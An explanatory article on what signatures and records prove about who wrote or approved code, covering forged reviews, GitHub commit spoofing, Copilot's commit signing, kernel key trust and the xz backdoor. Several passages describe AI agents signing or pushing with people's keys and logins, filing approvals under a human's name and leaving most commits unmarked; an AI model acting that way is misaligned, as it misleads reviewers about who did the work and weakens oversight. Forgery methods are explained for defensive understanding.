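# Proving who or what produced a review, comment or code change, and how an AI reviewer can be identified

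## What a signature proves and what an identity is

Code review is the practice of having someone other than the author read a change to a program before the project accepts it. Software projects record who wrote and who approved each change, and they consult those records when a change turns out to be faulty or malicious. Digital signatures make part of the record checkable, because anyone can test whether a particular cryptographic key produced a particular signature. The test doesn't show who held the key or who judged the code. For a long time, projects could mostly ignore those questions unless somebody reported a stolen key. The questions have become pressing because AI agents now write, review and approve code, sometimes through accounts and keys that belong to people. An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps.

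### Commits, pull requests and approvals

Most projects keep their code in Git, a version control system that stores the history of a set of files as linked snapshots called commits. According to Git's documentation, a commit holds the full directory structure at that moment, the ID of the commit or commits before it (its parents), an author, a committer, the time each acted, and a message. Git copies the author's name from the user's settings as plain text, without checking it. Git never alters an existing commit, so a developer who "amends" one gets a new commit with a new ID. Merging joins one line of work to another and often produces a commit with two or more parents.

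On GitHub, a widely used site for hosting Git projects, a change usually arrives as a pull request. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines this as a proposal to merge changes from one branch, or line of development, into another. The developer creates a branch, commits to it and opens the request. Colleagues then discuss the changed lines while automated tests run. Anyone with read access to the project can submit a review, and GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists three options: comment, approve and request changes. "Approve" signals that the change is ready to merge. Administrators can also block merging until the required approvals are in, in which case approving a change also helps authorize the merge.

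Git has no object type for reviews, only for commits, directory listings, file contents and tags. GitHub stores an approval in its own record of the pull request, so someone who has only a copy of the code has no approval to inspect, signed or unsigned, unless somebody has recorded it in another form.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives two properties of a good hash function: nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a hash chosen in advance, or two different inputs that produce the same hash. A hash can therefore stand in for the data.

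Git names each object by its hash. A commit's ID is the hash of its type, length and contents. The contents include the hashes of the parent commits and of the directory listing, which in turn includes the hashes of the files. Changing one character in an old file changes every ID that depends on it. A signature on one object's name therefore also covers everything the object refers to, according to Git's plan for replacing its hash function.

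All of that depends on the hash function being secure, and Git's original one, SHA-1, is weak. On 23 February 2017, researchers presented two different inputs with the same SHA-1 hash. An attacker who can do this could, in principle, obtain a signature on a harmless file and present it with a harmful one. Git moved to a hardened version of SHA-1 that resists the 2017 attack, and in late 2018 the project chose SHA-256 as the successor. The changeover has been slow. According to Git's list of breaking changes, SHA-256 becomes the default for new repositories only from version 3.0. Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Source Control*, reported on 2 December that the version then in preview, 2.98, was still the third-from-last release before 3.0.

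Signing adds a pair of mathematically related keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and may give the public key to anyone. To sign a message, the owner's software typically hashes it and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. To check the signature, a verifier hashes the message again and runs a calculation with the public key. The calculation succeeds only if the message is unchanged and the matching private key made the signature. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) warns that a failed check shows only that the signature is not valid for that data under that key, not whether the data is correct.

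The same standard distinguishes verifying a signature, which is only the calculation, from validating it, which also requires assurances such as that the signatory is who they claim to be, that the public key is mathematically sound, and that the claimed signatory had the private key when the signature was made. Until a verifier has those assurances, NIST refers only to a "claimed signatory". In its example, anyone with a working key pair can sign a message and claim that the President of the United States signed it. The calculation will still succeed, so an impostor can make a false claim of identity without breaking any cryptography.

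If an authority registers public keys without making applicants prove that they hold the matching private key, an attacker can register someone else's public key under a different name and then claim to have signed that person's messages.

### Certificates and attestations

The usual remedy is a certificate. A certification authority, which is a body the verifier already trusts, checks who somebody is and then signs a statement containing that person's name and public key. The verifier can then link the signature to the key and the key to the name, but has to trust the authority's checks and the authority's own key. NIST's glossary adds that a certificate indicates that the named person has sole control of the private key. The certificate can't guarantee this, because the authority checked the evidence when it issued the certificate and can't see what happens to the private key afterwards.

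An attestation, like a certificate, is a signed statement, but it is about a specific thing such as a file or a commit rather than a key. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a framework for securing how software is built, contrasts attestations with bare signatures. A bare signature on a file carries one bit of meaning, and the signer and verifier have to agree beforehand what that bit means, such as "we built this" or "this is fit for release". An attestation includes the claim explicitly. It has a subject, usually the hash of the file or commit, and a predicate, which is the claim, such as the build command somebody ran or a reviewer's acceptance. An envelope around the two carries the signature.

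In SLSA's model the signature denotes only who created the attestation. Whether the predicate is true is a separate matter, and a key holder can sign a false predicate as easily as a true one. (Remote attestation, in which hardware reports what software a machine has loaded, shares the name but is a different technique.)

### Identities, credentials and the life of a key

An identity is the person, organisation or system that a name refers to. A credential is anything that someone presents to support a claim to that identity, such as a key, certificate, access token or login. NIST uses "credential" more narrowly, for a record that ties an identity to some means of authentication. In NIST's definition of authentication, a claimant demonstrates that they are the person associated with an account by proving that they possess and control something bound to it. The proof establishes possession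 and control, and the claimant's identity is inferred from that.

That inference fails in ordinary situations. A programmer called Leif may have one key on a laptop and another on an office machine, so two keys belong to one identity. If five people on a team share a key, a signature doesn't show which of them made it. A thief with a copy of Leif's key can sign exactly as Leif does. Leif can also replace all his keys and still be the same person. NIST's signature standard handles these cases by defining the owner of a key pair as the entity *authorized* to use the private key. No calculation on a signature can show whether the signer had that authorization.

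An identity outlasts its keys, so someone has to manage the link between them. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* is the US government's general guidance on this, and NIST announced a draft of its sixth revision on its *Key Management* page in December 2025. The first step is to issue a key pair, which either the owner or a trusted party can generate. A trusted party that generates the pair for the owner also knows the private key and could sign in the owner's name. Someone then records that the public key belongs to the owner. This record is the binding, and every later check relies on it.

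Where a private key is stored determines who else can sign with it. If the key is in a file, any program running under the owner's user account can normally read it. A hardware token can sign without releasing the key, though a program on the same computer may still be able to send it data to sign.

Rotation means replacing a key on a schedule, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen key if nobody notices the theft. The owner stops signing with the old private key, but verifiers keep the matching public key for as long as anyone needs to check old signatures. Revocation is an announcement that verifiers should stop trusting a key, typically after a theft. The mathematical check does not distinguish signatures the owner made before the theft from signatures the thief made after it. The date inside a signed record does not help much, since a thief can enter any date, so a verifier needs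 independent evidence of when the signature was made.

Recovery restores Leif's access after a lost key or a lockout. This often requires issuing a new key, so somebody has to decide whether the person asking is Leif without an old key to check. An emailed link or a help desk call can then be the weakest credential, because anyone who gets through it receives a new key bound to Leif's name.

### A review in Leif's name

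Leif comes from the documentation of attest, a small tool that files signed records of code reviews. CorvidLabs' *Signing & identity* describes how attest works in enough detail to follow a forgery from start to finish.

Suppose a stranger wants a project to believe that Leif has approved a commit. The stranger runs the tool's key generator and gets a new key pair in a moment, without having to prove anything. The stranger then files a review with the reviewer set to "human:leif", a confidence of 0.95 and a flag for human approval. The tool puts these fields in a fixed order, leaving out the two reserved for the signature and the public key, and signs the resulting bytes. It then adds the signature and the stranger's public key to the record.

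A verifier who receives the record rebuilds the same bytes and checks the attached signature against the attached public key. The check correctly passes, because the holder of that key did sign those bytes and nobody has changed the commit, the verdict or the reviewer's name since. But the name was false when the stranger typed it, and the signature protects a false name from tampering just as well as a true one. The record also supplies its own key, so the check could hardly have failed. CorvidLabs acknowledges that a reviewer is just a string.

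The remedy has to be a rule from outside the record that the project already trusts. The tool reads such rules from a policy file, and they differ in which false records they catch. The table shows how each rule would treat three false records that all name "human:leif" as the reviewer, assuming the project trusts two keys, Leif's and its build server's.

| Rule in the policy file | Signed with a stranger's key | Not signed | Signed with the build server's key |
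|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's name must be on an allowed list | passes | passes | passes |
| Any signature must come from a trusted key | fails | passes | passes |
| Record must carry a signature from a trusted key | fails | fails | passes |
| "human:leif" must sign with Leif's own key | fails | fails | fails |

Only the last rule, which the tool calls signer pinning, ties a reviewer's name to a specific key. A list of trusted keys keeps strangers out but lets insiders sign as one another. Pinning protects only the reviewers in the map, so if a project pins Leif but forgets a colleague, another insider can still sign as that colleague.

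With pinning in place, a valid record is evidence about Leif, but its strength depends on matters outside the cryptography. Whoever added Leif's public key to the policy file had to get it from Leif, not an impostor. Anyone who can edit that file can change whose key counts as Leif's. The tool has no system yet for distributing, rotating or revoking keys, so if a thief takes Leif's laptop, a person has to notice and remove the key by hand. The project can set a maximum age for records so that old approvals expire, but this doesn't stop a thief from signing new ones.

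### Five questions about a signed review

Suppose that all of this is in order and a record arrives with Leif's name and a valid signature from Leif's pinned key. Leif may have read the change and typed the verdict. Leif may have lent the laptop to a colleague, or asked a language model for a review, skimmed the result and signed it. Or an agent running under Leif's user account may have found the key file, written the review and filed it overnight, human-approval flag included, since that flag is only an option on the command line. The record can look the same in every case. Five questions separate them:

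1. Which key signed?
2. Whose key is it?
3. Who or what was using it?
4. Which program or model produced the text?
5. Who made the judgement?

Checking a signature mathematically shows which key signed. A binding, such as a certificate or a pinned key, shows whose key it is, to the extent that the people who maintain the binding did their work. The owner does not have to be human, and NIST's standard counts a device or a process among the entities that can own a key. The signature does not show who wrote the review or who judged the code. When a careful person works alone, the key holder tends to do both, so projects could infer all of this from the name and usually be right.

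A name and a key don't identify an AI reviewer the way they identify a person. CorvidLabs gives both "human:leif" and "agent:claude" as examples of reviewer names, and a project can pin either one to a key in the same way. Leif is one person, but Claude is a family of models from Anthropic that many people can run at once, each with different instructions. The pinned key identifies whoever controls it, in this case one operator's installation. A second operator can run the same model under the same name elsewhere, and the first can switch to a different model and keep the name.

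*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes several things that such a name might mean. One is the model, meaning the trained weights, which stay the same until someone retrains them. Another is the agent, meaning the model together with its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), tools and credentials, all of which the operator can change. A third is the workload, meaning one running process. A single configuration may have thousands of these running at once. Any of the three may also act under an authorization that a person or organisation has delegated to it. Under this scheme, two deployments of the same weights are the same model even when their instructions make them behave quite differently.

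In the paper's terms, existing credentials authenticate the container and not the content. They can establish that a trusted process is responding, but not which weights and prompt are shaping its output. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys (secret strings that grant access to a service) and others let them use credentials issued to people. When an agent signs with a person's key, the signature misleadingly identifies that person as the signer.

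Behaviour cannot identify who or what produced a single review, which is usually all a project has, because, as the paper also points out, the same prompt can lead to materially different actions on successive runs. The paper goes too far in ruling out behaviour as a sign of identity altogether, since answers that vary individually may still show a pattern over many trials. It also concludes that agents need an identity system designed from first principles, but that does not follow, at least for signing reviews. Keys and bindings work as well for a machine as for Leif, although a key does not prove what did the reviewing.

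Leif remains the same reviewer when the keys change, but an AI reviewer can easily become a different one under the same key. Suppose an operator replaces the instruction to reject any change that lacks tests with an instruction to approve anything that compiles. The key, the name and the model's weights stay the same, and every signature still checks out, but an approval from that reviewer no longer means that the change has tests.

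## How GitHub records who made a commit

A commit on GitHub can have several names attached to it, some much easier to fake than others. Git stores an author and a committer, the commit may contain a signature made with somebody's key, and lines at the end of the message may credit co-authors. Since 12 October 2026, GitHub has also recorded which account uploaded each commit, but only for some customers.

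### Author and committer

The author field is for the person who wrote the change, and the committer field is for the person who added it to the project's history. OpenZiti's *Why We Verify GitHub Commits* offers the guess that Git keeps them apart because early Linux kernel contributors emailed their changes, and a maintainer committed them with the contributor still listed as author.

Git takes both fields from the user's settings without checking them. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting commits*, GitHub then links the commit to an account if the email address in the commit matches one on the account. Anyone who knows a developer's address can therefore make a commit that GitHub displays with that developer's picture and a link to their profile.

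Impersonating a bot is no harder. In OpenZiti's example, a user called Bob changes two Git settings so that his commits carry the email address of github-actions[bot], the account that GitHub's own automation uses. When he pushes a commit (uploads it to GitHub), GitHub shows it as the bot's work. Bob needs permission to push to the repository, but not the bot's password or key.

Attackers do forge commit identities. ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* analyses a commit dated 9 January 2026 in the name of Guillermo Rauch, the chief executive of the web company Vercel. The attacker forged the author and committer and wrote a message that mimics a routine bug fix, including a false pull request number. The commit can be opened at a web address under actions/checkout, one of GitHub's own projects, although nobody merged it there. GitHub shares storage between a project and its forks (copies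 made by other users), so a commit in a fork can also be opened under the parent project's address.

In June 2025 a developer did the same with an AI agent's name, and described the result in *GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits*. The coding agent in Copilot, GitHub's AI programming assistant, works on a task in a temporary environment on GitHub's servers and opens a pull request. GitHub now calls it the cloud agent. The developer gave the agent a task, downloaded the result and made a new commit using the author identity from the agent's commit. On GitHub the new commit appeared to come from Copilot. It lacked the green "Verified" badge that GitHub gives to properly signed commits, but Copilot didn't sign its real commits then either, so readers couldn't use the badge to tell them apart.

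### How signing works

Git can sign commits with GPG, a long-established program for signing and encrypting files, or with SSH, whose keys many developers already use to log in to servers. The steps are nearly the same for both:

1. The developer generates a key pair. For SSH a single command is enough. GPG takes more work, but a GPG key can have an expiry date and its owner can revoke it.
2. The developer adds the public key to their GitHub account. If an SSH key is already there for logging in, its owner has to upload it again as a signing key.
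3. The developer tells Git which key to use. For SSH, the Strategy Unit's *Verifying Git Commits* (2025) gives the settings: `gpg.format` is `ssh`, `user.signingkey` is the location of the key file, and `commit.gpgsign` is `true`, which makes Git sign every commit.
4. At each commit, Git puts together the directory listing's ID, the parents, the author, the committer and the message. It signs that text with the private key, inserts the signature as an extra header and hashes the whole object to get the commit's ID.
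5. When the developer pushes the commit, GitHub separates the signature from the rest and checks it against the public keys on the account.

According to *About commit signature verification*, GitHub labels a commit "Verified" if its signature passes the check and "Unverified" if the signature fails. An unsigned commit gets no label. Most commits are unsigned, so an unsigned forgery doesn't stand out.

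GitHub also looks at the committer's email address. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) lists "no_user" and "bad_email", which both concern that address, among the result codes. Large organisations can issue S/MIME certificates to their staff instead of having anyone upload a key. GitHub then checks the signature against the certification authorities that Mozilla's browsers trust.

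### Whom the badge refers to

GitHub's "Verified" badge refers to the committer, although GitHub's pages display the author more prominently. In May 2026, a forum user called handwritter described how an attacker can exploit this in *GitHub commit Verification logic flaw and bypass*. The attacker names Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, as author and themselves as committer, then signs the commit with their own registered key. The signature is valid, so the badge appears beside Torvalds's name.

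GitHub's vigilant mode is a partial remedy. If Torvalds switched it on, GitHub would mark the commit "Partially verified", because a committer's signature does not show that the author consented. But vigilant mode is off by default, and only the person being impersonated can turn it on, so an attacker can choose someone who hasn't.

Even when author and committer are the same person, the badge means only that a key on that person's account made the signature. As with Leif's signed review, it doesn't show who or what was using the key. A signed commit can still be careless or malicious. OpenZiti also warns of intruders who take over an account, and of contributors who slowly earn a project's trust before adding harmful code, as happened with the xz compression library.

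Committers often don't use a key of their own. When a logged-in user edits a file on GitHub's website, GitHub signs the commit with its own key, known as web-flow. Mockus (2026) searched an archive of 5.87 billion public commits for *Claimed or Attested?* and found signatures on 17.59% of them. The web-flow key alone appeared with more than 30 million author names. About half of all authors had commits signed by a platform but none signed with a personal key. Only 0.74% had used a key that looked personal, which Mockus defined as a key that appeared with no more than 50 author names.

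Some of those "personal" keys may have several users. Mockus looked at keys that had signed commits under exactly two author names, which an existing database treated as different people. In 72% of these cases, the two had no name or email detail in common, and Mockus concluded that two people were sharing a key. That conclusion may be premature, because a maintainer who commits and signs someone else's patch leaves the same pattern.

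### A badge that lasts

Under the policy it announced in *Persistent commit signature verification is generally available* (2024), GitHub checks a commit's signature once, when the commit arrives, and stores the result. The "Verified" badge stays even if the owner later replaces or revokes the key. Otherwise, every routine key change would turn years of legitimate commits "Unverified". GitHub also stores the time of the check, which someone who steals the key cannot change by backdating a commit. Anything the thief pushed before the owner noticed also keeps its badge, so an investigator has to compare the timestamps with the date of the theft.

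GitHub can also give the same commit the badge under more than one ID. Git signs the commit's text without the signature but includes the signature when it computes the ID. Anyone who can rewrite a signature into a different valid form can therefore give the commit a new ID. *Git Hash Chain Malleability* (Ginesin, 2026) shows how to do this for every GPG signature scheme that GitHub supports, and for S/MIME.

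The clearest case is ECDSA, a signature scheme based on elliptic curves. An ECDSA signature is a pair of numbers (r, s), and verification computes a point on the curve and checks only its x-coordinate. Replacing s with n − s, where n is a public constant of the curve, reflects the point across the x-axis, which doesn't change its x-coordinate. So (r, n − s) is also a valid signature, and it can be computed from the first without the private key. GitHub marked both versions "Verified" and kept a separate record for each.

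Both versions have the same files, author and message, so an attacker can't use this to slip in different code, and software that fetches a commit by its full ID still gets the right files. A blocklist of bad commit IDs fails, though, because the attacker can push the same commit under an ID that isn't on the list. Likewise, a review record that identifies a commit by ID won't match the other version. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Ginesin had told GitHub about the problem in March, and that neither Git nor any hosting site had dealt with it when the paper came out in July.

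### How Copilot came to sign its commits

Repositories can require every commit to be signed. Copilot's agent could not sign its commits at first, although other bots, such as the dependency updater Dependabot, already could. The developer who forged a Copilot commit in June 2025 therefore had to turn the requirement off before accepting the agent's real pull request, and decided that the productivity gain was worth it.

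*Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (November 2025) confirmed that the agent could not sign commits and that GitHub disabled it wherever a rule required signatures. GitHub's first solution was to let administrators exempt Copilot from the rule while keeping it for people. This was better than dropping the rule for everyone, but it meant that the agent's commits were the ones without cryptographic evidence of their origin.

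On 20 March 2026, GitHub added a link from each Copilot coding agent commit to the log of the session that produced it (*Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*). The link is in the commit message, in a trailer (a labelled line of text) called Agent-Logs-Url. The log contains the prompts, the agent's responses, the tools it used and the files it changed. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, anyone with access to the repository can read the log, and users can archive a session but not delete it. An auditor can therefore see what somebody asked the agent to do, including any instructions they sent while it was working.

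A forger can copy an Agent-Logs-Url line from a real commit as easily as a name, and for two weeks the agent's commits had this link but no signature. On 3 April 2026, GitHub announced in *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* that the agent now signed all its commits. This let the agent work without an exemption in repositories that require signatures, and the signature also protects the link from later changes.

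GitHub's *Application card* for the Copilot agents states that the signature provides confidence that the cloud agent made the commit and that nobody has altered it. GitHub's documentation does not name the holder of the signing key, but the holder is very probably GitHub itself. The agent works in a temporary environment that GitHub destroys after each session. GitHub's general rule for bots is further evidence. A bot's commit gets the badge only if the request authenticates as the bot and contains no author, committer or signature details. This suggests that the bot logs in and GitHub signs the commit. If so, the signature is GitHub's own assurance that its service made the commit, and an outsider has to trust GitHub's internal controls.

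"Copilot" is a service that uses several language models, so two signed commits by "Copilot" may come from different models.

### Copilot as author, the human as co-author

The agent's commits list Copilot as the author and the person who started the task as co-author. Git has no field for co-authors, so by convention they are listed in a trailer beginning "Co-authored-by:", followed by a name and an email address. But *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) found that coding agents more often appear as co-authors of commits whose main author is the user than as the authors.

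Copilot's arrangement is more accurate about who produced the code, since the human may have written only a short request. In that case, "co-author" overstates the human's role. The trailer identifies who asked for the change but does not show that they read it. A trailer written by the agent's service is still better evidence than one typed by hand, because GitHub can identify the account that started the session.

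### The account that pushed

GitHub requires a login for every push, so it has always been able to tell which account was uploading, but it didn't keep a lasting record of this for each commit. On 12 October 2026 it introduced one (*Push attribution for commits in limited public preview*, 2026), and it now shows the pusher alongside the author and committer. GitHub gives the example of an attacker who gets into a minor account and pushes commits in a trusted maintainer's name. With push attribution, the minor account appears next to the forged name. Only customers on GitHub's Enterprise plan can ask to join the preview, so most open-source projects don't have it yet.

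The same release has an optional rule, "Committer must match pusher", which blocks a push if the committer's email address isn't a verified address on the pusher's account. It would block Bob's forgery, because he doesn't own the bot's address. But the rule doesn't check the author field, so an attacker can still name Torvalds as author and themselves as committer. The June 2025 forgery would also get through if the developer changed only the author. As GitHub words it, the rule also stops a developer from pushing a colleague's commits unchanged, a normal practice in some teams. GitLab, a competing host, describes a similar check on the committer's address in its *Push rules*.

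### One commit through all the records

Suppose Leif asks a coding agent on his laptop to fix a bug in a project that has push attribution. The agent writes the fix and commits it with Leif's Git settings, and Git signs the commit with Leif's key. The commit message ends with a line crediting Claude as co-author. The agent then pushes the commit with Leif's login.

| Record | What it shows | Who supplies it | Who can forge it |
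|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Leif | Git, from settings on the laptop | Anyone who can make a commit |
| Committer | Leif | Git, from settings on the laptop | Anyone who can make a commit, unless the project enforces "Committer must match pusher" |
| Signer | Leif's key | Git, using the private key; GitHub checks the result | Any person or program that can use Leif's key or add a new one to his account |
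| Pusher | Leif's account | GitHub, from the login | Any person or program that can use Leif's login |
| Co-author trailer | Claude | The agent, if its settings say so | Anyone who writes the message; they can also leave the line out |

None of these records is forged. Leif's settings, key and account produced the first four, so they all point to Leif, who may not have looked at the code. The agent appears only in the trailer, which is the easiest record to fake or omit. If Leif had given the task to Copilot's cloud agent, the author field and the signature would point to the agent's service, and the trailer would name Leif.

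### When the agent leaves no trace

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which language models wrote a computer-checkable proof of a theorem used in quantum complexity theory and made all 2,778 commits in the project's history. An audit of the records found 464 commits under accounts named after agents and 324 under human accounts with a trailer crediting an agent. The other 1,990, or 72%, named only humans. This was unintentional. In the early phase, the agents ran on the developers' own computers and used the Git credentials they found there, and the team gave them separate identities only later.

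Nobody knows the true number outside that project, because the marks depend on each tool and its settings. OpenAI's Codex makes its commits under the developer's login, and *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found a mark on fewer than 2% of them. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code can replace its trailer with any text, and users of the code editor Cursor can switch its trailer off.

Trailers can also credit an agent that contributed nothing to a commit. TechSpot reported that Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code had begun adding Copilot as co-author to every commit, even for people who had disabled its AI features. A Microsoft engineer called this a bug, and the company withdrew the default. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of security fixes, accordingly treats every trailer and bot name as a declaration and avoids the phrase "verified authorship".

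In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could recognise an agent's commits without the marks, using 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories. They removed the marks from known agent commits and trained detectors to find those commits among the rest. Given a random agent commit and a random human commit, the best detector gave the agent's the higher score about 86% of the time. But agent commits made up only 5.9% of the total, and at that rate at most a third of the commits a detector flagged were an agent's. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, since the "human" group must include unmarked agent work like that in the proof project.

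The detectors relied mostly on the size of the change and the length of the message. In a typical repository, the median commit message was 73 words long for Claude Code and 10 for humans, so a user who asks the agent to be brief removes much of the evidence. One detector trained without Claude Code's commits did little better than chance on them. Horikawa and colleagues recommend using detectors only to choose which commits to examine more closely. They advise the makers of coding agents to record the agent's part when it commits, because later detection can't restore a mark that somebody has removed.

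## The Linux kernel's web of trust and the xz backdoor

GitHub links a key to a person through an account, and GitHub decides who controls that account. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, exchange most of their changes by email and vouch for one another's keys. Their keys follow the PGP standard, for which GPG is the usual program. In PGP, one person can sign another's public key together with the name attached to it, which means that the signer believes the key belongs to that person. These signatures form a web of trust, which anyone can follow from a key they already trust to one they have never seen, without a certification authority.

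### Meeting and signing

Developers often sign keys when they meet at conferences. Konstantin Ryabitsev, an administrator of kernel.org, the site that hosts the kernel's source code, organised one such exchange for the 2013 Kernel Summit. Ryabitsev (2013), in *Pubring and instructions for the KS 2013 keysigning*, had collected 36 keys by email and warned people not to sign any of them yet, because nobody had checked whose they were. The plan for the day was as follows:

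1. Ryabitsev reads out the hash of the file containing the keys, so that everyone can confirm they have the same file. Someone in the room confirms that the speaker is Ryabitsev.
2. Participants carry a printed list of names and key fingerprints. (A fingerprint is a short string that identifies a key.)
3. A developer who wants a signature approaches another participant, who finds the name on the list and asks for government-issued ID. The participant can instead ask questions about kernel work that only that developer could answer.
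4. If the answer is convincing, the participant puts an X beside the name.
5. Back at a computer, the participant signs every key marked with an X and uploads the result.

Kernel developers have disagreed about what a signer should check. In 2011 some insisted on photo ID, while others objected that people had already obtained signatures with fake documents. According to kernel.org's current guidance, *Getting a kernel.org account*, a signature means that the signer has worked with the person and vouches for them, and the goal is not to verify government credentials.

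A developer who can't travel may use a video call if the signer has met them before or has worked with them for some time. The signer recognises the developer's face or talks about patches and discussions they have shared, and the developer reads the key's fingerprint aloud. Signers should insist on a webcam and watch for deepfakes, since attackers have good reason to want their keys in the keyring.

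### The path to Torvalds's key

The kernel's keyring is a public collection of developers' keys. To join it, a regular contributor needs a signature from at least one key already in it. *Kernel developer PGP keyring* explains that this lets the administrators trace every key back to Linus Torvalds's, through a chain of signatures of any length. The collection is still growing, and *Kernel developers PGP keys*, the log of changes to it, shows seven additions in about two weeks. The log also shows the administrators removing signatures that rely on SHA-1, the hash function that researchers broke in 2017.

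Kernel.org reserves accounts for maintainers and prominent developers, and an applicant needs signatures from two people who already have one. According to *Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board Elections* (2020), a mailing-list thread, one signature was enough if it came from Torvalds or one of five other named people. Approval was automatic for anyone who had the signatures and appeared in MAINTAINERS, the kernel's list of who looks after which code. The administrator who created the accounts admitted that a malicious person in that job could subvert the whole process.

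Suppose that Leif starts contributing to the kernel. Asha, a maintainer, has signed Leif's key, and Torvalds has signed Asha's. Nadia has never met any of them and wants to check a patch from Leif:

1. Nadia downloads Torvalds's public key from kernel.org and compares its fingerprint with one from another source. If she gets this wrong, the later steps are worthless.
2. With Torvalds's key she checks the signature on Asha's key. It passes, so Torvalds has vouched that the key is Asha's.
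3. With Asha's key she checks the signature on Leif's key. It passes, so Asha has vouched that the key is Leif's.
4. With Leif's key she checks the signature on the patch.

Step 3 is weaker than step 2 because Torvalds vouched for Asha's identity, not for how carefully she checks other people's. In *kernel.org status* (2011), another mailing-list thread, the developer Frank Eigler argued that a signature on a key doesn't prove how rigorously the signer investigated, so the reliable part of the web is "only one hop deep". GPG therefore lets Nadia record separately whether she believes a key is Asha's and whether she trusts Asha to sign other keys. The kernel.org script for updating a local copy of the keyring allows only one hop. It accepts a change only if the latest update is signed with a key that either Torvalds or the user has signed directly.

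### Keeping a key for years

In 2011, intruders compromised kernel.org's core systems. According to Ryabitsev's *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide*, the administrators have since assumed that any part of the infrastructure could be compromised at any time, and they tell people to trust the developers and never the servers. Developers sign releases with their own keys. An intruder on the server can replace a release but can't sign the replacement with a developer's key, so anyone who checks the signature will notice. GitHub signs edits made on its website with its own key, so people who rely on those signatures must trust GitHub rather than the developer.

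This makes developers' computers a more attractive target, so most of the guide is about protecting keys. A "PGP key" is usually several key pairs. One of them, the Certify key, can add and revoke the others, change the names on the PGP key, extend its expiry date and sign other people's keys. The others, called subkeys, handle everyday work such as signing code or decrypting mail. By default, GPG uses one key pair for both certifying and signing. Ryabitsev recommends creating a separate signing subkey and removing the Certify key from the everyday computer.

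The developer then keeps the Certify key on an encrypted drive and connects the drive only when needed. Ryabitsev also recommends printing the key on paper, writing the passphrase by hand in the margin, and storing the printout somewhere like a bank vault. The subkeys go on a hardware token. The Linux Foundation, the non-profit that supports kernel development, offers a free token to anyone who is listed in MAINTAINERS or has a kernel.org account.

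Other developers' signatures vouch for the Certify key, so how much Leif loses in an accident depends on which key is involved:

| What happens | What Leif does | Must people vouch for him again? |
|---|---|---|
| The key is about to expire (by default, two years after he made it) | Extends the date with the Certify key | No |
| He loses the token with the signing subkey | Revokes the subkey with the Certify key and adds a new one | No |
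| A thief copies the Certify key | Revokes the whole key and makes another | Yes |
| He loses the Certify key and every backup | Makes a new key | Yes |

If the stolen key had signed kernel releases, the developers would also re-sign them with a new key, according to *Linux kernel releases PGP signatures*. Some newer systems avoid this upkeep by using certificates that expire within minutes, but keys in a web of trust must last long enough to collect signatures.

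### Signing a patch sent by email

Most kernel developers don't sign their commits. They send changes to mailing lists as patches, and converting a commit into a patch discards its signature. kernel.org's patatt tool signs the email instead, putting the signature in the message header, where it doesn't interrupt discussion of the code.

If Leif has already told Git which PGP key to use, he only has to install patatt's hook, a small script that Git runs automatically, and every patch he then sends with Git's email command will carry his signature. A maintainer can fetch the patch with another tool, b4, which checks the signatures before the maintainer applies it.

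In Ryabitsev's example, a set of three patches from July 2022, b4 prints a tick beside each patch and lists two signatures. One is made with the developer's PGP key. The other is a DKIM signature, which a mail server adds to show that a message came from its domain, in this case kernel.org. An intruder who controlled the mail server could produce the DKIM signature but not the PGP one.

b4 also needs to know whose key it is checking. Ryabitsev recommends combining the web of trust with "trust on first use", in which the software accepts the first key it sees for a name and raises an alarm if a different one turns up later. This shows that patch 100 came from the same key as the previous 99, even if nobody has ever met the sender.

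When the maintainer applies the patch, Git creates a new commit, and the patatt signature stays in the email. Ryabitsev recommends that maintainers sign their tags, which are named points in a project's history. When another maintainer pulls the work, Git checks the tag's signature. That signature covers everything up to the tag, including patches by many other people, but identifies only the person who made the tag.

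### The xz backdoor

In 2024, an attack on XZ Utils, a set of data compression tools that most Linux systems include, made kernel developers look again at how they establish trust. Lasse Collin had long maintained XZ Utils almost alone. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a first patch, followed by many useful ones. In 2022, people posting as Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to bring in another maintainer. Many who have studied the case suspect that both names were false and that whoever used them was working with Jia Tan. By March 2023, Jia Tan was a maintainer and was publishing releases.

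Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of xz, which Jia Tan published in February and March 2024, contained a backdoor. Its code was hidden in files that looked like test data. A script that unpacked it during the build was in the release archives but not in the project's Git repository. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads the xz library indirectly. On those systems, the backdoor would have let anyone with a particular private key run commands.

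Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and announced the backdoor on 29 March 2024, before the affected versions had reached most stable Linux distributions. Nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind Jia Tan. *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, from LF Decentralized Trust, the part of the Linux Foundation that works on digital identity, describes Jia Tan as a fictitious developer and most likely a state actor.

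The attacker didn't need to steal a key, because Collin had given Jia Tan the authority to publish releases. Most of the checks a user could have made would therefore have passed:

| Check on the backdoored releases | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the signature on the archive valid? | Passes | Jia Tan made the archives and signed them |
| Does the key belong to a current maintainer? | Passes | Jia Tan was one |
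| Is it the same key as before? | Passes | Jia Tan had signed releases since 2023 |
| Did the publisher have permission? | Passes | Collin had granted it |
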